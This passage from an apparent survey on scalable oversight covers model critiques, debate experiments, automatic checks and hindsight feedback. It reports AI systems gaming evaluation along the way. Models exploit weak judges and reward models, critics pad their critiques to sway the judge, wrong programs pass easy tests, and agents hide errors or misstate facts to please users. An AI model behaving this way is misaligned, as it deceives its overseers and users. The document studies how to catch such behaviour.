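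McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code, and used RLHF to train a critic called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that others could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers also asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which should have made the test harder for models. CriticGPT still caught many more of the bugs than human reviewers did. When the errors were ChatGPT's own, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

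CriticGPT's main weakness was inventing bugs. Critics that listed more problems caught more real bugs, but they also made more false or trivial complaints. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems the critic listed, but they don't know what balance would produce the best training data.

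They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", mostly on subjects other than code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases the critique led them to lower the rating substantially. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, the first annotators had clearly missed some serious errors.

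Neither study trained a model on the improved judgements to see whether it gave better answers. McAleese and colleagues say this would have been too expensive, and warn that critics might introduce new biases. If a critic consistently misses one kind of bug, annotators who trust it may stop looking for that kind themselves. The programs were also short, whereas an AI agent's work may span many files.

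### Debate before a less informed judge

A critic's claims also need checking. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, which gives each a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a less informed judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question the model.

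A single adviser can easily mislead people who don't know the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a model's true and false arguments were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people are more likely to defer to a model when they think it knows more than they do.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, two models could read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't. The models argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a program checked whether each quotation was genuine. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

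| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate brought human judges close to the accuracy expected of people who could read the story. The judges also had some idea of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

Khan and colleagues then selected more persuasive arguments without using the correct answers. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, where it most helped the models arguing for wrong answers. If that pattern held generally, training models to win debates would be safer than training them to please one annotator.

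But the genuine quotations were probably essential. The researchers acknowledge that without them, a model defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. Debate is also a slow way to get labels, since the study's 6,476 judgements took more than a thousand hours of human judging, or at least nine minutes each.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but giving the judge the article worked better still. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. This suggests that debate helped Khan's judges mainly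 by showing them evidence, and that it helps less when a judge has the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues also let a model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, where the model argued unopposed, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but also accepted right ones slightly less often.

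Later experiments help explain when an opponent is useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles and another criticise the solution before a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected barely rose.

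The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and if the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish this as a rule. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique may provide most of the benefit of a debate with less work.

Results with human judges are positive but modest when the debaters can't quote a text hidden from the judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, with about half of them deliberately given a false belief about the topic at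 the start. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy made no significant difference.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still not far above guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was well within what chance could produce. A weighted vote among several human judges reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 but gave no comparable gain in most other settings.

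Debate can also be used to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style maths problems. The model wrote solutions and, in a separate role, critiques arguing that those solutions were wrong. A weaker model voted eight times on whether to accept each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

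With only the weaker judge, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed there much longer. Training with an answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The stable accuracy is probably more useful than the extra two points, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

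In early runs of the debate experiment, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from fully explaining a complicated error. The judge was always an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show how well debate would work with human annotators.

### Checks that need no annotator

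A program can sometimes do the checking instead. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no demonstrations of reasoning and no human comparisons. The reward came from simple rules that compared maths answers with a key, ran programs on tests, and checked the format of the response. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

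DeepSeek avoided a reward model for this reasoning because it expected the model being trained to exploit one after long training. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added demonstrations and a reward based on human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on automatic checks has since become common for reasoning models, usually alongside other kinds of feedback.

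Once someone has written the tests or the answer key, an automatic check is easy to repeat, and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer doesn't affect the result. But a check of the final answer doesn't assess the reasoning, so a model can get full marks with a bad argument. Even a perfectly accurate check doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will carry over to new problems. In the 2026 debate experiment, models trained on the answer key showed a larger difference in reward between training problems and new ones than models trained with an AI judge did.

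The checks can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real problems in Python software, and a model passes a task if its changes pass the project's tests. Professional developers screened the tasks before OpenAI released the set in 2024. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

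The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could reflect memory. A low score could reflect tests that reject correct solutions, and using those tests as a reward would teach a model to guess what the test writer had in mind. Tests can also accept wrong solutions. Wen and colleagues' models learned to write wrong programs that passed the easiest tests.

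Formal proofs allow a stricter check. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before it, so nobody has to understand the argument to know it is valid. People still have to read the theorem's formal statement, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem would also pass.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. Leike estimated that each paper at a machine learning conference takes 12 hours of reviewing. At that rate, reviewing all 722 manuscripts would take 8,664 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Lean removes most of that work for the results it covers. For the others, mathematicians,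 like annotators, have to decide whether an argument they didn't write is correct.

### Judging after the outcome

Annotators could also wait to see what happens before judging. In the earlier example of a hidden installation error, an annotator who tried to open the software the next day would find that it didn't work, so the AI agent would gain nothing by hiding the error.

Waiting for real outcomes would slow training, so in *RLHS* (2025) Kaiqu Liang and others simulate them. An annotator sees what would probably happen if someone followed the model's advice, and then rates the advice. Suppose a chatbot tells a shopper that a camera has a feature it lacks. The shopper would probably be pleased with the answer at first, but not after seeing what happens once they buy the camera.

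Liang and others tested this method on three tasks in which a model advises a user, and in experiments with people. Models trained this way gave advice that served users significantly better than advice from models trained by standard RLHF with immediate feedback, and users remained satisfied. They also found some evidence that the benefit carried over from one task to another. The method addresses the focus on short-term feedback that OpenAI admitted to after its GPT-4o update.

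The method depends on how realistic the simulated outcomes are. A customer discovering that a product lacks a feature is fairly easy to simulate, because the product's specifications are on record. Liang and others accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in many stages over a long period. Career advice, for example, may take months to pay off, and the result also depends on the user's employer and on luck. Even a real outcome can mislead, since someone who takes two incompatible medicines may feel fine for weeks and rate the dangerous answer highly.

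### Matching the remedy to the cause

The evidence column below distinguishes between improving judgements and improving trained models. The table includes results from training a model only for rubrics, debate, automatic checks and hindsight feedback.

| Remedy | Cause of failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with more time | Time and knowledge, until models exceed the experts | Strong for better judgements, but experts still miss many errors |
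| Rubrics | Time and knowledge, for errors the writer anticipated | Moderate, with gains measured partly by similar rubrics |
| Model-written critiques | Time, and some gaps in knowledge | Good for finding errors, untested for training better models |
| Debate | Unseen facts, if the debaters can show genuine evidence; sometimes knowledge | Good with verified quotations, mixed without them; one promising training result with an AI judge |
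| Automatic checks | Time and knowledge; unseen facts if the program can inspect them | Strong where the tests or answer key are sound |
| Hindsight feedback | Unseen facts that show up in the outcome | Promising, but limited to a few advice tasks |
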